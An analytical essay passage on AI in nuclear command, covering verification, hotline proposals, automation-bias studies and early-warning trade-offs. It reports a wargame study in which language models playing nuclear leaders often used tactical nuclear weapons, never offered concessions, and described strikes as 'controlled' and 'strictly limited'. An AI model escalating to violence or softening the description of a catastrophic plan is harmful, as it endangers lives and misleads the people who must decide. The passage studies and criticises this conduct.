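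| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Not covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Human required by implication | Unwritten |

No entry in the table keeps AI out of support, warning or planning. The fourth premise is true for these uses because these governments have not tried to create a political barrier. Certification rules may still delay AI there, but a system that was shown to work would meet them. Only launch authority has a political barrier whose strength could be tested.

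### Could anyone check?

Lin thinks that international limits on AI in nuclear forces are very unlikely because any such agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Arms-control treaties have mostly limited things that satellites can photograph, such as silos, submarines and missile tests. AI is developed indoors, mostly by civilian companies. Inspecting a command centre would not help much, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code that is actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. A government that signed would also give up useful software without knowing whether its rival had done the same.

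Commitments to human control would be hard to verify. Staff could load a different program an hour after inspectors left, whereas digging a new silo takes months. A government that let foreigners study its warning software would also be teaching them how to fool it. If the software is a neural network, even an honest host could not point to the line of code that decides what counts as an attack.

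Lin's argument is strongest against limits on AI that threatens other countries' forces, such as software for tracking submarines, because every government would like such AI for itself but not for its rivals. It is weaker against limits on automated launch, because most leaders don't want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, whatever their rivals do, so they have little reason to cheat. This may be why the decision to launch is the one subject on which American and Chinese presidents have agreed in writing. Their reluctance also means that the agreement rules out little that they would otherwise do. A government that came to fear a disarming strike would be tempted to build an automated system, and might do so in secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter.

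A norm can work without inspectors. Nobody inspects for compliance with the nuclear taboo, but a violation would be impossible to hide, unlike new software in a bunker. The 1991 withdrawals of tactical nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since each side announced its own and nobody verified them. Lin wants countries to limit their own AI through similar self-restraint, because much of the danger to a country comes from its own bad software. The United States, for example, would be safer without an unreliable warning model even if Russia had one.

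Easy verification does not guarantee a treaty either. New START covered missiles and bombers, which are far easier to count than computer programs. It was the last agreement limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and it expired in February 2026, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

Confidence-building measures help rivals avoid misreading each other. They are less demanding than a treaty, and most need no proof that a technology is absent. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a set that two scholars published in September 2026. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a military hotline for AI incidents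 and a ban on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command networks. He also wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same phrase for very different degrees of autonomy.

The hotline is the easiest of these to defend. If an American program accidentally entered a Chinese command network, Beijing might have minutes to decide whether Washington had ordered an attack, and a call could help even without inspections. But a government that had ordered the attack would make the same call, so the hotline would be more useful if the two militaries had already used it for smaller incidents. The shared definition of human control would be the hardest to agree on. One side might count an officer who approves a machine's assessment after 20 seconds as exercising control, and the other might not. Neither government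 has endorsed the proposals, which would make accidents less dangerous but do little to stop nuclear forces from adopting AI.

### A human decision in name only

Even if everyone keeps a promise of human control, it can also fail to give humans meaningful control. Lin imagines a fully automated chain of command in which the leader at the end is free to refuse but has no basis for refusing, because all her information comes from the AI.

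Even people who do have other information often fail to use it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and responded to events. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

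The participants were students with little at stake, and a duty officer has far more training. But the students' task was easier in one respect, because the correct answer was always on the screen. In a warning centre, the other sensors may give ambiguous readings or may not have detected anything yet.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with a little knowledge of AI tended to trust it too much. The difficulty of the task and a description of the adviser as highly competent also affected how much participants relied on advice, whether it came from a human or an AI. People therefore defer to other people as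 well as to machines, and a president who accepts a general's assessment without question also exercises little independent judgement.

The result about competence complicates nuclear surety, because certification exists to show that a system is highly reliable and so would give officers the kind of description that encourages deference. If officers had time to recall the conditions in which the system had failed, a certificate that listed them might do less harm.

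A person's approval means something only if she could realistically have refused. To refuse, she would need some evidence that has not passed through the AI, time to examine it, and confidence that a mistaken refusal would not end her career. Stanislav Petrov had the time, and his doubts came from his own work on the system as an engineer. None of the pledges requires any of these conditions. The Senate committee's draft comes closer, because it would require that people be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons and related military AI, and it would create a repository of failures and near misses. If the repository also recorded how often officers overruled a system, a rate close to zero over many years would be a warning that human approval had become a formality. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon testing office that would have to check these systems faces a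 proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### AI models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Whether deferring to AI is dangerous depends partly on the advice it gives. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model.

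| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model's percentages cover 14 appearances, because a game against a copy of itself counts twice, so 14% in the last column is two cases and 7% is one. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the accident rule turned a less extreme choice into all-out war, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in its one case.

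These rates are much higher than those in Schneider and colleagues' wargame with human players, where no more than 21% of the teams in any group used nuclear weapons. The games are too different for a direct comparison. Payne's games lasted up to 40 turns and each ended with a winner, which may have encouraged the models to play to win.

GPT-5.2's results changed most when the scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot isolate their effect. Still, a real launch decision has a deadline of minutes, and anyone who tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it too passive, if anything.

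The models also never chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. At most they reduced the violence. This is relevant to planning and advice, where software would draw up the options and a person would choose. A president would keep full authority to choose but might not notice that the list had no concessions on it. The wording might not alarm anyone either. GPT-5.2 described one plan for several nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", just before the accident rule turned it into all-out war.

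OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced these models with stronger ones, so the percentages don't show what current systems would do. They also come from a game, and nobody has proposed letting a chatbot make a president's decisions. Developers can still use the method to run hundreds of simulated crises before a planning staff sees a tool, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing of frontier models to proliferation and arms control. Good results would be only mildly reassuring, since a model might behave differently in a real crisis than in a test.

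### The cost of keeping AI out

Excluding AI completely would have its own dangers, because the existing system makes mistakes too. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 happened without machine learning. Lin accepts that AI could resolve conflicting signals faster. If it saved two minutes of assessment, a president with ten minutes to decide would have twelve, provided that commanders left the extra time for the decision.

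AI could also help with the "never" half of the always/never rule. The Pentagon continuously checks people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as money trouble, drug use and security violations. Lin suggests that software could sort this information and flag cases for a human to review. It could also help control access by recognising authorised people from the way they walk. A mistake might get an officer suspended for a week, but there would be time to correct it. A blanket ban on AI would lose the benefit for very little gain in safety.

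AI's effect on early warning is harder to judge. Lin believes that an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken NORAD's false attack of November 1979 for a real one, because realistic exercise data imitate everything the sensors would show. Whether it would have done so depends on where it got its data. Officers recognized the alarm as false because the satellites themselves showed no missiles. Software might have found the contradiction within seconds if it had compared the displays with the satellites' direct feeds, but it would have been fooled if it had received only the simulated data. In Petrov's case the satellites were wrong, and a machine-learning system would have helped only if its training had included sunlight reflected from high clouds at a similar angle.

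AI that prevents false alarms could still fail to reduce risk if officers became less likely to catch the ones that remain. Suppose the present system produces ten serious false alarms in some period and officers miss 1% of them. The expected number that get through is 0.1. Now suppose AI prevents nine of the ten. If officers still miss 1%, the expected number falls to 0.01. But if they have come to trust the system and miss 10%, it is 0.1 again. If they accepted a false alarm as often as Skitka's students followed wrong advice, it would be 0.65, more than six times the original figure. The figures for alarms are invented, but they illustrate why engineers have to measure how the people around such a system change, as well as how accurate it is.

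Lin lists several conditions that make AI in nuclear forces less risky, including low stakes, time for a person to review the output, a known right answer to test against, and the ability to carry on without the AI if it fails. Software that predicts when parts will break meets nearly all of these conditions, but software that declares an attack meets hardly any. Engineers could still keep the existing warning system running separately in case the AI fails.

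Such a separation would allow a compromise in which machine-learning software could flag an alarm as possibly false but never raise one. Officers would receive the ordinary warning and might also see a note that the heat signature resembled earlier reflections of sunlight. They would still have to guard against trusting the note too much. If the software cast doubt on a real attack, leaders might wait and lose the missiles in their silos. A country with hidden submarines could still retaliate, but a country without them might not be able to, so its leaders would have more reason to want software that also raises alarms.
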